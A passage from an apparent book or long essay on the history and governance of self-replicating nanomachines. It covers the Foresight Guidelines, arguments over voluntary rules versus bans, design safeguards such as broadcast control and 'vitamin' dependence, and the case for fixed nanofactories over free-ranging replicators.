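Rothblatt summarized the rules as a flowchart, which is a better way to think about them than a point score. She first asked whether a technology replicates itself. If it doesn't, developers may go ahead as long as it is healthy for workers and the public and doesn't threaten national security. If it does, she asked whether it replicates in a controlled environment, whether anyone audits the replication, and whether the operator is ethical. A technology that fails on environment or auditing is ruled out, however good its other safety practices are. But she left out the important rule that a machine must not be *capable* of replicating in the wild. A machine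 that could live outdoors but had never left its tank would break that rule and still pass her question about the environment.

Rothblatt also pointed out that the drafters wanted rules that were both specific and minimal. In her experience as a lawyer, those aims conflict because spelling out every case makes a regulation longer.

### Why the rules were voluntary

The drafters had in mind the safety rules for moving genes between species, which biologists were learning to do in the early 1970s. The biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment with tumor viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli* because colleagues feared it might create an infectious cancer. As Reynolds (2003) describes in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, scientists then publicly called for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly microbes, and researchers generally observed it until a 1975 meeting at Asilomar,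 California, produced detailed safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these official for the research it funded. Many private companies submitted their work for review even though the rules didn't bind them. The NIH relaxed the rules as the early fears faded.

Reynolds considered this the most successful case of technology control in the twentieth century. He thought it worked largely because of professional culture. If most people in a field believe in a rule, people in every laboratory can act as regulators and spot bad conduct that a government inspector would miss.

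He may be right about the culture, but the biologists' rules were also tied to funding. Scientists who wanted NIH money had to follow them, and the Foresight Institute had no federal research budget to attach its own rules to. The biologists had also begun with a moratorium on particular experiments, and the Foresight group never proposed one.

The group also wrote the guidelines defensively, because somebody else might impose bad rules if researchers didn't write sensible ones. Reynolds hoped that if Congress suddenly took fright at nanotechnology, it would already have the careful thinking in the guidelines to draw on.

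The drafters didn't intend the rules to stay voluntary. In version 3.7 they wrote that the guidelines would eventually need to be specific enough to support a legal framework, and they mentioned laboratory certification, random inspections, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. They also wanted legal liability for misuse from the start, with criminal prosecution where appropriate.

Jacobstein seems to have grown more confident in voluntary rules over time. In 2004 he wrote that professional norms might "in some instances" prevent unsafe practices as effectively as law does, and in 2006 he called them "at least as effective" without offering new evidence. He also conceded in the 2006 version that a sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that the public would probably want elected representatives to have some oversight.

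### The 99.99 percent argument

The group's main argument against a ban was that it would have to be perfect. A 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but the Foresight Institute wrote in 2000 that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01 percent who ignored it. (Jacobstein later changed "would" to "could".) The countries that obeyed would be worse off economically and militarily and would lose the technology's medical and environmental benefits. If the rules were too strict, research might go underground.

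In version 6, Jacobstein added that governments had violated the treaty against biological weapons "on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Controls on nuclear weapons had worked better, but bomb makers need scarce fissile material, while molecular manufacturing would mostly need carbon, which is abundant.

The 2000 version had used biological weapons to make nearly the opposite point. It suggested that moral repugnance might have slowed their development and use, even though they were relatively easy to make. The two claims are compatible, since a norm can restrain many people while others cheat. But the two versions give very different impressions of whether restraint works.

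The group said there were reasonable arguments for and against treaties, and it endorsed no specific proposal. Jacobstein argued that molecular nanotechnology was a way of making things, not a weapon, so it was more like chemistry than chemical weapons. He therefore thought that banning the whole technology by treaty would be a mistake, but that it might be appropriate to add particular weapons to existing treaties.

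Reynolds, who had been at Monterey and later edited the draft of version 4, gave a fuller version of the argument. He compared three policies: a total prohibition, a military monopoly, and modest regulation combined with a strong civilian research program.

Reynolds thought a ban would fail for four reasons. First, it would be hard to define. If it covered only assemblers, researchers could legally do nearly all the preparatory work and finish it in secret, but if it covered all related research, it would cripple chip-making and biotechnology. Second, the work was easy to hide, because laboratories often built their own microscopes and needed nothing like a uranium enrichment plant. Third, officials would have to approve any research close to what was banned, which would slow honest scientists without stopping the others. His last and biggest objection was that a ban would have to be almost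 perfectly effective. He put the figure at 99.999 percent, and argued that the few secret projects that survived would give rogue states a monopoly while everyone else lacked countermeasures.

Reynolds thought military control would be a little better, but he expected it to produce absurdities like those of the early atomic age. In 1953 a scientist who had left the US atomic weapons program asked the government for a secure safe because he thought some calculations he had done in his own laboratory must be secret. He had no security clearance, so he had broken the law by producing them. Reynolds also thought secret military machines would be more dangerous, since fewer people would be able to find the faults.

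That left modest regulation. Reynolds was willing to have the government regulate research for safety, for instance by requiring that replicators depend on elements not found in the natural environment. He also accepted that a moratorium on "some specific aspects" of nanotechnology might be appropriate one day, as it had been for biotechnology, but he didn't think it was appropriate yet.

### Banning one kind of machine

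In his April 2000 paper on gray goo, Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" built as non-biological hardware. He exempted biological work, because the NIH rules already covered it, and software simulations, because he considered them essential preparation. He also exempted designs such as the broadcast architecture, which he regarded as inherently safe.

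Freitas's phrase would work better in a law than Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator, because "foraging" covers the machine's ability to feed itself, which the definition leaves out.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, argued that societies already regulate most technologies according to how dangerous they are. Anyone can buy bleach, while pesticides are more tightly regulated and treaties forbid chemical weapons. Highway flares are legal, but nuclear explosives are restricted to a few states. He saw no reason to treat nanotechnology differently, and proposed a moratorium or legal ban on the most dangerous machines, with lighter regulation for the rest. He expected a few criminals to break such a law, as they break drug laws, and wanted monitoring and defenses to deal with them.

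Freitas still opposed a ban on the whole field, as he and Merkle had in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They evidently didn't think the argument against banning nanotechnology also applied to a ban on foraging replicators.

They were right, because most of the 99.99 percent argument depends on what the people who obey a ban have to give up. Giving up all molecular manufacturing would deprive them of cheap goods, new medicines and the means to defend themselves, and would give anyone who cheated an enormous advantage, but they would lose almost nothing by giving up only machines that can live and multiply outdoors. Jacobstein maintained that such machines had no use in manufacturing, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military or commercial value in gray goo. The defensive nanorobots in Freitas's plan for clearing the air didn't replicate, so they would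 remain legal under a ban on foraging replicators.

The argument is partly right, because a replicator multiplies and a single group that evades the ban might be enough to cause a disaster. But a single group that ignores a voluntary rule might do the same, even if 99.99 percent of developers follow it. This risk is a good reason to prepare defenses under either system, but not a reason to prefer the voluntary one.

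Even an imperfect ban could be valuable, especially if defenders need time to build defenses. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 groups could build a foraging replicator, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing one in any given year. The world could expect ten releases a year, and the first would come after about five weeks on average. A ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave one group. This group would probably be more reckless than the others, so suppose its yearly chance is one in ten. The average wait would then be ten years.

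Reynolds's other objections are harder to dismiss. A narrow ban still needs a definition, and work just short of the line would remain legal. This is less serious for foraging replicators than for assemblers, because getting from a factory arm to a machine that can digest a forest would take much more development, and a secret program would have to do it alone. But the work would be just as easy to hide. Defenders might also want to build a few dangerous replicators to test their countermeasures, as vaccine researchers keep dangerous viruses. A government that wanted to cheat could then call its program defensive.

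### Who would enforce it?

Hughes agreed with the Foresight group that a ban on whole technologies was unrealistic, but he thought voluntary rules were also inadequate. He called professional self-regulation a welcome first step that could buy time. After that, he wanted international agreements, backed by agencies that could inspect laboratories and by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He thought governments had to set up this system before the dangerous machines existed.

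Hughes's own examples show how difficult that would be. The biological weapons treaty had no means of investigation or enforcement, and neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" of its nuclear facilities. Nanotechnology laboratories would be smaller and harder to find than bomb factories. Hughes thought AI would be even harder, because the idea of a "facility" wouldn't apply and governments would have to watch for dangerous AI across the world's information infrastructure. He admitted his proposal might sound as quixotic as the bans he rejected.

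But Hughes weakens the case for relying on a professional community. The Foresight rules could influence people who went to Foresight conferences, wanted insurance and cared what their colleagues thought. Those pressures wouldn't apply to a secret military program. An inspector might not find such a program either, but inspections would at least make someone responsible for looking.

Rothblatt proposed a treaty to create IntelRep, an organization modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat, with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators. Member countries would let IntelRep monitor their nanotechnology companies, and Rothblatt expected those countries to prosecute anyone who infringed its monopoly. It would pay for itself by selling the technology's benefits, perhaps after raising money on the stock market. This would settle who gives approval, but it would also give IntelRep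 a financial reason to build machines that Jacobstein thought manufacturers didn't need. Rothblatt also wanted to allow replication in open environments, which the Foresight group had ruled out from the start.

The Foresight group could have supported Freitas's narrower ban without changing its position on the rest of nanotechnology. Jacobstein had compared the field to chemistry, not to chemical weapons, and a foraging replicator would be the obvious counterpart of the chemical weapon. In their 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler wrote that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". Jacobstein used the paper's engineering argument in version 4 the same year but left out the prohibition.

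## How do broadcast and vitamin designs stop a machine from spreading?

Jacobstein called two replicator designs inherently safe. The broadcast design leaves out the machine's building plan, and the vitamin design leaves out a part, fuel or substance the machine needs. Most of the other controls on the Foresight list add something, such as a clock, to a machine that could otherwise run by itself. An added part can break or an engineer can remove it, but a machine that lacks something it needs can't run by itself until somebody does the work of supplying it.

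### Taking the plan out of the machine

Early designs for self-copying machines stored the building instructions inside the machine. John von Neumann, the mathematician who first worked seriously on the problem, imagined a machine floating among spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine following instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if it isn't, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. It then copies its tape onto the blank tape in the new machine and switches that machine on, after which copying can continue without human help.

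Participants in a 1980 NASA summer study wanted to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would build more factories from local materials. Their designs carried full plans on board, but they noticed that this wasn't necessary. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes their alternative, in which the computer on the Moon only manages the machinery, and workers on Earth send the information the factory needs to replicate.

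Drexler and Merkle applied the idea to molecular machines in 1992, largely to make the machines simpler. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed replacing on-board computers and stored instructions with signals sent as changes in pressure. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Merkle's first design that year still had an on-board computer, along with a pressure sensor that picked up instructions through the surrounding liquid. By the end of the year he had moved the computer outside the machine. He called the resulting machines "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

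In the finished scheme, one ordinary-sized computer holds the plan and works out every movement. It signals each movement to all the constructors at once, and they move their arms accordingly, so a million constructors make a million identical parts at the same time. To make a different product, the operators send different instructions. Freitas and Merkle compare this to the Connection Machine, a computer in which one complex processor sent the same instructions to many simple ones.

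A constructor that washes down a drain still has a working arm, but it has no plan and no way to work out its next movement. Hall's simple assembler needs 10¹¹ movements to build a copy and makes a million of them a second. At that rate, a machine that had stored one second's worth of instructions before losing the signal would finish one hundred-thousandth of a copy and stop. In Merkle's first design, the escaped machine might still find chemical fuel in its surroundings. In later designs, sound waves carry both the power and the instructions, so a machine out of range loses both.

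A living cell has a natural version of this arrangement. Its nucleus holds the DNA and sends out instructions as molecules of messenger RNA, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an experiment in which researchers blocked one type of messenger molecule and cut production of the matching protein by 98 percent. Blocking all the messages stops the cell from making proteins and replicating.

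A broadcast machine resembles a ribosome in that it can do nothing by itself. The comparison doesn't extend to the whole cell, which carries its nucleus with it and copies it every time it divides. A broadcast machine is safe only if the source of its instructions, the equivalent of the nucleus, stays at the factory.

Freitas and Merkle think replicators are also safer when their instructions are less abstract. A machine that can follow only instructions like "move one nanometer to the left" needs a huge number of messages to build anything. But a machine that can carry out the instruction "build a copy of yourself" must already contain the plan, so its owner's radio signal only starts the copying.

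### RepRap's vitamins

The RepRap is a 3D printer designed to print parts for more RepRaps. *Vitamin*, a page on the project's wiki, defines a "vitamin" as anything that goes into a RepRap but that a RepRap can't make. The list includes motors, chips, wiring, circuit boards, the power supply, bolts, steel rods and grease. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, adds the nozzle, which has to stay solid at the temperature that melts the plastic, so a printer of this kind can't print its own nozzle from that plastic.

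The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech, part 3* rates the RepRap as about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half its own parts, and making parts is only half the job, with assembly the other half.

The RepRap printer depends on "vitamins", parts it cannot make itself, but this dependence does little to contain it. Its developers wanted the printer to spread, so they originally planned to use only vitamins that people could buy anywhere in the world. Humans likewise need vitamin C from outside their bodies, and this has done little to limit where they live. Under the Foresight rule of 2004, the required input should instead be "available only where deliberately provided".

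In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring how available an ingredient is by dividing its concentration in the surroundings by its concentration in the machine. If an ingredient makes up 1 percent of the surroundings and 10 percent of the machine, the ratio is 0.1. For a safe vitamin, the ratio should be as close to zero as possible everywhere except at the factory.

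Biologists already use this kind of dependence. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes therapeutic gut bacteria whose designers removed the gene for making thymidine, an ingredient of DNA. The gut supplies thymidine, so the bacteria survive there but die within 72 hours outside it. A common, stricter safeguard makes artificial cells depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature.

Freitas and Merkle also calculated how much of a vitamin their own proposed assembler would need. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives its size as 203,908,873 atoms, nearly all of them carbon and hydrogen. Only 60 atoms, 30 of silicon and 30 of tin, come from vitamin molecules. They go into the tips of the tools, where they aid reactions. Silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth, but the assembler can't extract it from sand, so it has to be supplied with the right molecule ready-made.

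Without the vitamin needed to make its tools, an escaped assembler couldn't build a copy with working tools, but the assembler itself might still work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the machine needs no vitamins while it makes products entirely from carbon and hydrogen. A vitamin that serves as fuel would be more restrictive, since the machine couldn't do anything once it ran out.

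The tiny quantity is also a weakness, because a thief could easily carry enough tin to make many assemblers. A gram contains about 5 × 10²¹ atoms, enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁰ assemblers, which would together weigh about 660 kilograms. A designer who cared mainly about safety would choose a vitamin that the machine needs in bulk.

The missing input can also be a condition or a human action. If the chemistry worked reliably only at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the machine couldn't replicate in a warm forest. Sitaker suggests making a person do one step by hand, such as shoveling dirt into the machine or installing a fuse in each finished robot. Participants in the NASA study had used almost the same example to show how easily one could trivialize self-replication, because a robot that only has to put a fuse into an identical robot has done very little. The fuse still works well as a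 safeguard if the robots can't get fuses. The drawback of manual steps is the labor, and Sitaker points out that digging up raw material, the step most likely to damage things nearby, is also the one people most want to automate.

### Clocks, wires and off switches

How well a termination date works depends on how fast the machine copies itself. Drexler's replicator in a bottle doubles every thousand seconds, so a date one day away would allow 86 doublings, 20 more than it takes for the copies to weigh a ton in total. The copies must also inherit the original date, because if each new machine starts its own one-day clock, the population never has to stop growing.

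Counting generations would directly limit the number of machines. If a machine's descendants can copy themselves for only twenty generations, the population can't grow much beyond a million. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle include a stricter version called the fertility test, which checks whether a machine's offspring can make further copies. If all the offspring are sterile, a machine that copies itself every thousand seconds produces 86 copies in a day instead of 2⁸⁶.

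Routing control signals through the whole device stops a broken machine's parts from continuing to work. Suppose a replicator snaps in two and one piece contains an arm and a motor. If the wire to the arm runs through every other part of the machine, the break cuts it and the arm stops. This is useful against accidents, but it doesn't stop a machine that escapes in one piece.

An outside veto lets the operator switch a machine off by sending it a signal. Freitas and Merkle illustrate it with the rules of *BattleBots*, a television competition between armed robots. The rules required that the operator be able to override anything a robot did on its own. The robot's autonomous functions had to be off at the start, and a light had to show when they were on.

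The competition also required every robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second after the transmitter stopped, whatever the reason. This is much safer than relying on a stop command, because a dead battery or a jammed radio would block the command, but either would stop the robot under the one-second rule.

A machine that shuts down when it loses its signal is easier to disable, because anyone who can jam the radio can stop it. That is a nuisance in a factory and could be fatal in a medical device. A fully stripped-down broadcast machine needs no special circuit to shut down, because it has no instructions to follow once the broadcast stops.

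Biologists have had trouble with switches built into the organism itself. Freitas and Merkle report "only limited success" for so-called terminator crops, designed to keep engineered genes from spreading to nearby fields. They also describe a cleverer design, in which researchers gave tobacco one gene that prevents its seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. If the plant pollinates itself, its descendants keep both genes and grow normally, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds die.

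Natural selection works against a built-in switch if the thing carrying it can evolve, because any copy with a broken switch will leave more descendants than the others. The gut bacteria's safeguard is more secure because they would have to regain an entire gene to live outside the gut, which is much less likely than breaking one.

### Making every copying error fatal

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle give three conditions for evolution by natural selection: things multiply, their offspring resemble them, and the resemblance is imperfect. A useful replicator meets the first two by definition, so to prevent evolution, its designer has to make the copies exact.

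Von Neumann was interested in how machines might become more complicated over time, so he designed one that could survive some mutations. Drexler thought that mechanical replicators would naturally be bad at this. In a passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he calls a replicator capable of evolution "a distinct and challenging goal". Living things tolerate small random changes because they evolved through billions of years of them. Engineers arrive at their designs in large jumps, and a random change to a gearbox generally ruins it.

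"Generally" isn't good enough for a machine that makes billions of copies. Suppose that a replicator's plan is a billion bits long and that the copying mechanism gets one bit in a trillion wrong. The expected number of errors in each copy is

10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻³,

so about one copy in a thousand is faulty. By the time Drexler's replicator had produced 69 billion machines, about 69 million of them would have received a faulty plan directly from their parents. Most of those errors would do nothing or break the machine. But a few might produce a working variant.

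The Foresight Institute's encryption rule would make all 69 million of those machines useless. The designers have to choose a code in which every bit of the decoded plan depends on every bit of the encrypted one. A single wrong bit then turns the whole plan into random noise, and the chance that a billion random bits describe a working replicator is practically zero. One copy in a thousand is still faulty, but it fails to work instead of working differently, and the manufacturer loses 0.1 percent of its output.

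Ordinary encryption doesn't necessarily make a single error scramble the whole plan. A stream cipher, a common kind, combines each bit of the message with one bit of a secret key sequence. If one bit of the encrypted message flips, only the matching bit of the decoded message flips, so the mutation survives decoding. Other common ciphers work in small blocks, so an error garbles one block and leaves the rest intact. That would probably break something, but the damaged block might describe a part the machine can do without. An engineer could therefore follow the rule by encrypting the plan and still build a machine that works after a mutation.

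A checksum is a simpler alternative. The machine computes a short number from the plan and compares it with the correct value. If they differ, it stops building or destroys itself. But the checker is another part that can break, and the machine could then accept a faulty plan. The scrambled plan needs no checker because a machine can't build anything from noise.

Both methods protect only the plan. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix, who pointed out that a badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even from a perfect blueprint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in the DNA. Broadcast machines have no stored plan that could mutate, but they could still pass on a defect in their arms. To prevent that, engineers would have to check new machines against a standard that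 the replicators hadn't made.

### A map with 137 properties

Freitas and Merkle tried to list every choice a designer of a physical replicator could make, and came up with 137 properties. They grouped these into twelve main dimensions and four broad categories (Sipper 2005, *Book Review*). By their count in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the choices define more than 10⁷⁰ kinds of replicator. A set of 137 independent choices with a little over three options each would produce that many.

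Most of the map has little to do with safety, which depends most on whether the machine's instructions come from inside or outside, and then on how many vitamins it needs and how common they are. The range of materials it can use also matters. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has at least 285 systems for taking in different substances, while the marine bacterium *Brevundimonas diminuta* can grow on only a few kinds of sugars and amino acids. An escaped machine with the second kind of limit would be much less likely to find materials it could use.

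Freitas and Merkle also thought a replicator would be safer if it couldn't learn from its surroundings or exchange plans with other kinds of replicator, the way bacteria exchange DNA. Merkle had recommended in 1989 that engineers leave sex out of self-replicating machines because it helps living things evolve.

The Foresight Guidelines probably favor a single source of control for safety, while acknowledging that local control is more robust and adaptable. This preference is more debatable than their others, because a single transmitter lets the operator stop every machine at once but also lets anyone who seizes it command them all.

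Jacobstein described each of the 137 properties as a potential "control point" where engineers could add a safety feature or a way to deactivate the machine. But some of these properties depend on each other, so they aren't 137 separate safeguards. Moving the plan outside the machine improves several at once, including where control comes from and what the offspring can inherit, and all of those get worse if the plan later gets back inside.

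### How safe is "inherently safe"?

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They thought dozens of extra safeguards could make the probability of a malfunction "arbitrarily low". Jacobstein similarly wrote that layers of redundant controls could make replicators "arbitrarily safe", but he used "inherently safe" only to compare them with machines that lack such layers.

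The arithmetic behind these claims is simple. If a machine has three safeguards and each fails once in a thousand times, then all three fail together with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a single event defeats all three safeguards. A dishonest employee might sell the plan, the vitamin and the transmitter codes together, or one software error might affect all three safeguards. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the original figure. A fourth safeguard would barely help if the employee could sell that one too.

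The risk also depends on whether the one in a billion chance of losing all three safeguards applies to each machine separately. If it does, about a billion of the roughly 10¹⁸ machines at the end of Hall's example would lose them. When a technology works by making enormous numbers of copies, the probability per machine has to be extremely small to be reassuring.

Combining a broadcast design with a vitamin is still sensible, because the two tend to fail for different reasons. If someone steals the transmitter, the machines still need tin compounds, and a chemical spill that supplies those wouldn't give them instructions. I would trust three different off switches much less if they all ran on the same chip, because one fault could disable all of them.

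### When the missing input turns up

A vitamin that is rare when engineers choose it may be common twenty years later, which would weaken the safeguard even if nobody changed the machine. If the proposed assembler succeeded commercially and factories all over the world used it, its tin and silicon compounds would be in warehouses, pipes and waste ponds.

A machine might also be able to use a substitute for its vitamin. Freitas and Merkle had already found a possible one, as later research suggested replacing both of their vitamins, silicon and tin, with germanium. A fake signal could similarly defeat a broadcast design. Jacobstein's example of a broadcast machine uses encrypted instructions, which would stop a stranger with a transmitter from taking over. But each machine then needs a key to decode them, and if they all share one key, an attacker might get it by taking a single machine apart.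 Digital signatures would avoid this, because a machine could check messages without holding the key needed to forge them. Checking signatures takes significant computing power, though, and Merkle had simplified his constructors by removing the computer.

The machine might also carry its own supply of vitamins. Each copy needs only sixty vitamin atoms, so an assembler could store the silicon and tin for a million copies by adding less than a third to its atom count. The vitamin molecules would take up more room than the bare atoms, but a determined designer could still do this.

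Storing the plan on board may be harder at this scale. Hall's assembler has only ten million atoms, so it couldn't hold a list of its 10¹¹ movements even if every atom stored a bit, though a program with many repeated steps could be far shorter. Sitaker notes that saving memory looks like an outdated reason for a broadcast design when the chip in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, comes with a gigabyte, although memory might still be scarce in very small robots. Because a plan is only information, nobody can recall it after a leak, and the same is true of an AI model's weights.

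Manufacturers might save money by having machines make the missing vitamin themselves. In his 1992 design, Merkle expected early assemblers to depend almost completely on compounds that people supplied, and later ones to make some of those compounds internally where that was easier and cheaper. He expected people to keep supplying compounds that were cheaper to make in bulk, so cost wouldn't always work against safety. But cost would determine which compounds the machines still needed from outside, unless someone deliberately kept a vitamin among them.

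None of these safeguards stops a builder who leaves them out. Against such builders, Freitas and Merkle relied on mechanical versions of our defenses against harmful organisms, which they expected to work at least as well. The comparison is less reassuring than they seem to have intended, because those defenses have never put an end to epidemics.

Safe designs could still hinder someone trying to build a machine that spreads, depending on the safeguards they include. If that person obtained a replicator with a termination date, they might only need to delete the date. With a broadcast constructor that needs an artificial vitamin, they would have to add a computer and a complete plan, then either stockpile the vitamin or invent a way to make it from materials found outdoors.

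## Why did the designers conclude that self-replicators were unnecessary?

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler was already describing a desktop factory instead of a population of self-copying machines. He and Phoenix made the full case twelve years later in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a short paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract. Set out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

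1. Molecular manufacturing is useful only if an enormous number of machines work at once, so the number of machines has to grow quickly.
2. A factory can grow quickly by making the parts of more factories, even if no machine inside it can copy itself.
3. The abilities a machine needs to copy itself outdoors make it slower and more complicated, and add nothing to the product.
4. Manufacturers will therefore prefer factories whose machines don't work outside them.

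If this is right, nobody needs a machine that could run wild in order to make things.

### How much growth does a factory need?

Suppose that a fabricator, the smallest working machine in the factory, places a million carbon atoms a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds and a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one fabricator's yearly output is

10⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ grams,

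or a little under a nanogram. At this speed a gram would take more than a billion years, as Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out. A kilogram a year would take a trillion fabricators or slightly more, which is about 40 doublings from a single one.

A trillion fabricators would together weigh only about 28 milligrams if each were a solid diamond cube 200 nanometers wide, the size Phoenix chose. Thirteen more doublings would raise the output to about a kilogram an hour.

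So the nanofactory still involves exponential growth, and the word "exponential" is in the paper's title. But the calculation depends only on the number of fabricators, not on whether each one built its own successor or an assembly line built them all.

### Three kinds of copying

Hall distinguished reproduction from replication, borrowing the terms from the computer scientist Moshe Sipper. Reproduction involves variation, such as the mixing of genes, so the offspring can differ and evolve. Replication is a planned process that makes the same thing every time. An engineer would want a machine that only replicates, unlike bacteria, which reproduce.

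What Phoenix and Drexler call autoproduction requires less of a machine than self-replication does, because people have to help the machine make its duplicate. Like a blacksmith's tools, the lathes and mills in a machine shop can make most of the parts for another shop, but only with machinists to run them.

Hall used "self-replicating" more broadly than Phoenix and Drexler did, which causes some confusion. He applied the term to any system that makes every kind of working unit it contains, even if it needs outside help. A nanofactory that can make all its own parts meets this definition. So although Hall wrote that molecular manufacturing needs self-replication, and Phoenix and Drexler wrote that it doesn't, they were describing much the same engineering.

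Kurzweil (2006) complained that factories of this kind still have self-replication "hidden within the system". He was right, but Phoenix and Drexler objected to autonomous self-replication, and a factory that depends on deliveries and instructions doesn't replicate autonomously.

### Why a self-contained machine is a poor manufacturer

A free-ranging replicator has to rebuild its plan, digestive machinery, means of movement and shell in every copy. Machines in a factory can share what they need. One chemical plant can purify the feedstock for all of them, and one casing can keep out the air.

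In Phoenix's design, a single tiny computer runs a module of about 13,000 fabricators. The fabricators form flat sheets, with cooling fluid and dissolved feedstock on one side and a clean working space on the other. They never have to search for feedstock. More than a third of them are spares, because background radiation will break some. A self-contained replicator would have difficulty carrying that many spare arms.

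*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* (Templeton, 2005) gives red blood cells as an example. They don't divide. The bone marrow makes them and sends them out to do one simple job, so they don't have to carry the equipment for making more. A reader named Alex Goldman added that anyone who builds a billion replicators has also built the factory a billion times.

Hall had found another disadvantage, which is that giving a replicator a second arm does not shorten its copying time. It builds twice as fast, but there is twice as much of it to build. Specialized machines, however, can be both simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. Hall compared his simple arm, which takes 28 hours to copy itself, with a system of about 100 production lines for gears, shafts, struts and other parts. The second system would contain 2 × 10¹² atoms and place 10¹⁵ atoms a second, so it could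 make its own equivalent in two milliseconds.

Hall was deliberately exploring an extreme, and he expected the supply of energy and materials to become a limit. But even if the real system were a million times slower, it would still copy itself in 33 minutes.

Somebody would have to build the first such system, though, and one simple arm would take over 600 years to do it. Hall proposed letting the arm copy itself for 17 generations, which would take about 20 days. The resulting 131,072 arms would then build the complex system in another 42 hours. Phoenix likewise assumed that engineers would start with a fabricator able to assemble devices about as complex as itself. Self-copying machines may therefore be the quickest way to get started, even if they are unnecessary for production. Like Hall's arm, they would need instructions and feedstock from outside, but a developer would still have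 to handle them carefully until the safe factory existed.

### From a nanometer to a meter

A trillion fabricators produce a trillion tiny blocks, which then have to be joined together. Ralph Merkle's scheme for this, convergent assembly, joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that thirty doublings in width turn a block one nanometer across into a product one meter across, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

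Suppose the last stage takes 100 seconds to join eight half-meter blocks. The machinery one stage earlier is half the size and moves half as far, so it can finish a half-meter block in 50 seconds. Four of these smaller assembly modules therefore make eight blocks in 100 seconds, as many as the last stage needs. Sixteen modules of the next size down can keep those four supplied, and the pattern continues down to the smallest modules. Every stage handles the same amount of material per second, so none has to wait for another.

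An empty factory would deliver its first product after 200 to 300 seconds, depending on how early each stage can begin, and another every 100 seconds after that. The factory would occupy about 16 cubic meters. At a cubic meter every 100 seconds, it could make the parts for a second factory in about 27 minutes.

Drexler's 1992 design was smaller and slower. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would weigh about a kilogram and use ten stages of progressively larger machines to make a kilogram of product in an hour. None of the machines could copy itself, but if the factory could make every part it contained, it could produce its own weight in new factory parts in an hour. Phoenix's tabletop version, as summarized in the same book, would weigh 10 kilograms or less without its coolant. It would make four kilograms of diamond-like material in three hours and a duplicate of itself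 in as little as twelve.

Nobody has built any of these factories, and the designs assume that the hardest part, a working fabricator, already exists. Phoenix asked what engineers could do with one. His paper is good evidence that a fixed factory would be a better use of fabricators than releasing them, but it doesn't show that anyone can make a fabricator.

### Was the change political?

According to Templeton, who worked with the Foresight group, Kurzweil said over dinner in 2005 that he suspected the group had dropped self-replicators largely for political reasons. Templeton understood the suspicion because the political advantages were obvious, but he insisted that the engineering reasons were sound.

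The dates support Templeton. Drexler wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun abandoning small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and his factory design came eight years before Joy's essay. Politics may explain why the group publicized the idea so energetically in 2004, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from.

Kurzweil also thought that the world would eventually need replicators for defense. Templeton replied with an example in which a defensive machine takes half an hour to build, and the equipment it needs to copy itself takes another half hour. Starting from one replicator, defenders would need 30 doublings, or 30 hours, to get a billion machines. A factory that already had a billion constructors could make a billion machines in half an hour.

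This comparison unfairly favors the factory, which starts with a billion machines while the replicators start with one. If defenders had stockpiled a billion replicators instead, the replicators could make another billion in an hour, and the factory would be only twice as fast. Templeton conceded that replicators would overtake a factory of fixed size if the defenders needed vastly more machines. But he answered that a factory could also add constructors in an emergency, and would do so faster because constructors are simpler than complete replicators.

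Freitas agreed with Templeton that factories placed in advance to make non-replicating defenders should be enough. Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, accepted this for the early stages. But he expected attackers to become so varied and intelligent that defenders would have to multiply on the spot, a solution he thought biological evolution had "discovered". The human body supports his argument less than he suggests, because the white blood cells that fight a particular infection do much of their multiplying in the lymph nodes, away from the infection. This is closer to Templeton's scattered factories.

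### What the argument leaves out

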